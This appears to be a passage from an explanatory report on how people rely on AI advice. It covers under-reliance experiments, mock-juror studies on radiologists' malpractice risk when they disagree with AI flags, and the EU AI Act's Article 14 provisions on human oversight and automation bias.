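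Self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to give advice. Wolczynski and colleagues propose this as the reason for the higher acceptance, but they estimate that lower effort accounted for only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points. Another possible reason is that the group that always received advice got more needless suggestions to switch from one good option to another, but the researchers found no link between the number of these suggestions and later acceptance.

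Because the advice was always correct, the experiment could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. Participants who had already chosen a good option gained nothing by switching to the other one. The increase in acceptance was larger when the first choice had been poor, and self-rated experts ended with more good choices, but both results are exploratory. It is unclear whether people who stay more open to an AI's correct advice also become more open to its incorrect advice.

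### Legal risk and human oversight

A doctor may follow an AI that she recognises is probably wrong because she fears being blamed for overriding it. Suppose an AI flags a bleed on a brain scan and a radiologist thinks the flag is unlikely to be right. If she dismisses it and the patient does have a bleed, the patient's lawyer can point out that a computer found what she missed. If she orders another scan and the flag was false, the patient loses time and money but has little reason to sue. She may therefore order a scan she considers unnecessary. This would look like automation bias in a study of reliance, but knowing more about the AI's errors would not change her behaviour unless it also changed her legal risk.

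Mock trials suggest that this fear is reasonable. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments by researchers at Brown University and elsewhere in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had detected the problem, jurors sided with the patient in 72.9% of the brain cases and 78.7% of the cancer cases. They did so less often when the AI had also missed it, or when they knew the AI's error rate. The American Medical Association has called for laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected doctors only when they had followed the AI would make it even safer for them to defer to it.

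Whether a radiologist reads a scan before the AI flags it also affects how jurors judge her. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (March 2026), 282 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% faulted her if she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would be roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

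AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' explanation that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine and reward the more deliberate process. Reading twice takes longer, but the researchers expect it to reduce anchoring and automation bias. However, the experiment measured only the jurors' judgement, and the radiologist missed the abnormality in both versions. Reading twice could therefore protect a radiologist in court without making her more likely to catch the abnormality. AJMC (2026) also notes that the effect of reading twice on liability is unknown when the AI misses the abnormality.

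These results come from hypothetical cases in a legal system where lay jurors decide malpractice suits. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out that court-appointed experts determine liability in some other countries. These experts may know more than jurors about an AI's errors, and so may be less inclined to treat a doctor's disagreement with it as negligence.

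The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much.

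Article 14 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which in the original Act include medical devices.

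Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong advice seems to have misled even some of the doctors in Pakistan who had trained in judging AI output. Article 14 lets providers choose how to support oversight, so one might add an on-screen warning while another redesigns the workflow so that users must examine each disagreement. The article's wording on automation bias covers only over-reliance, although a hospital whose doctors routinely dismissed correct warnings would also have a serious problem.
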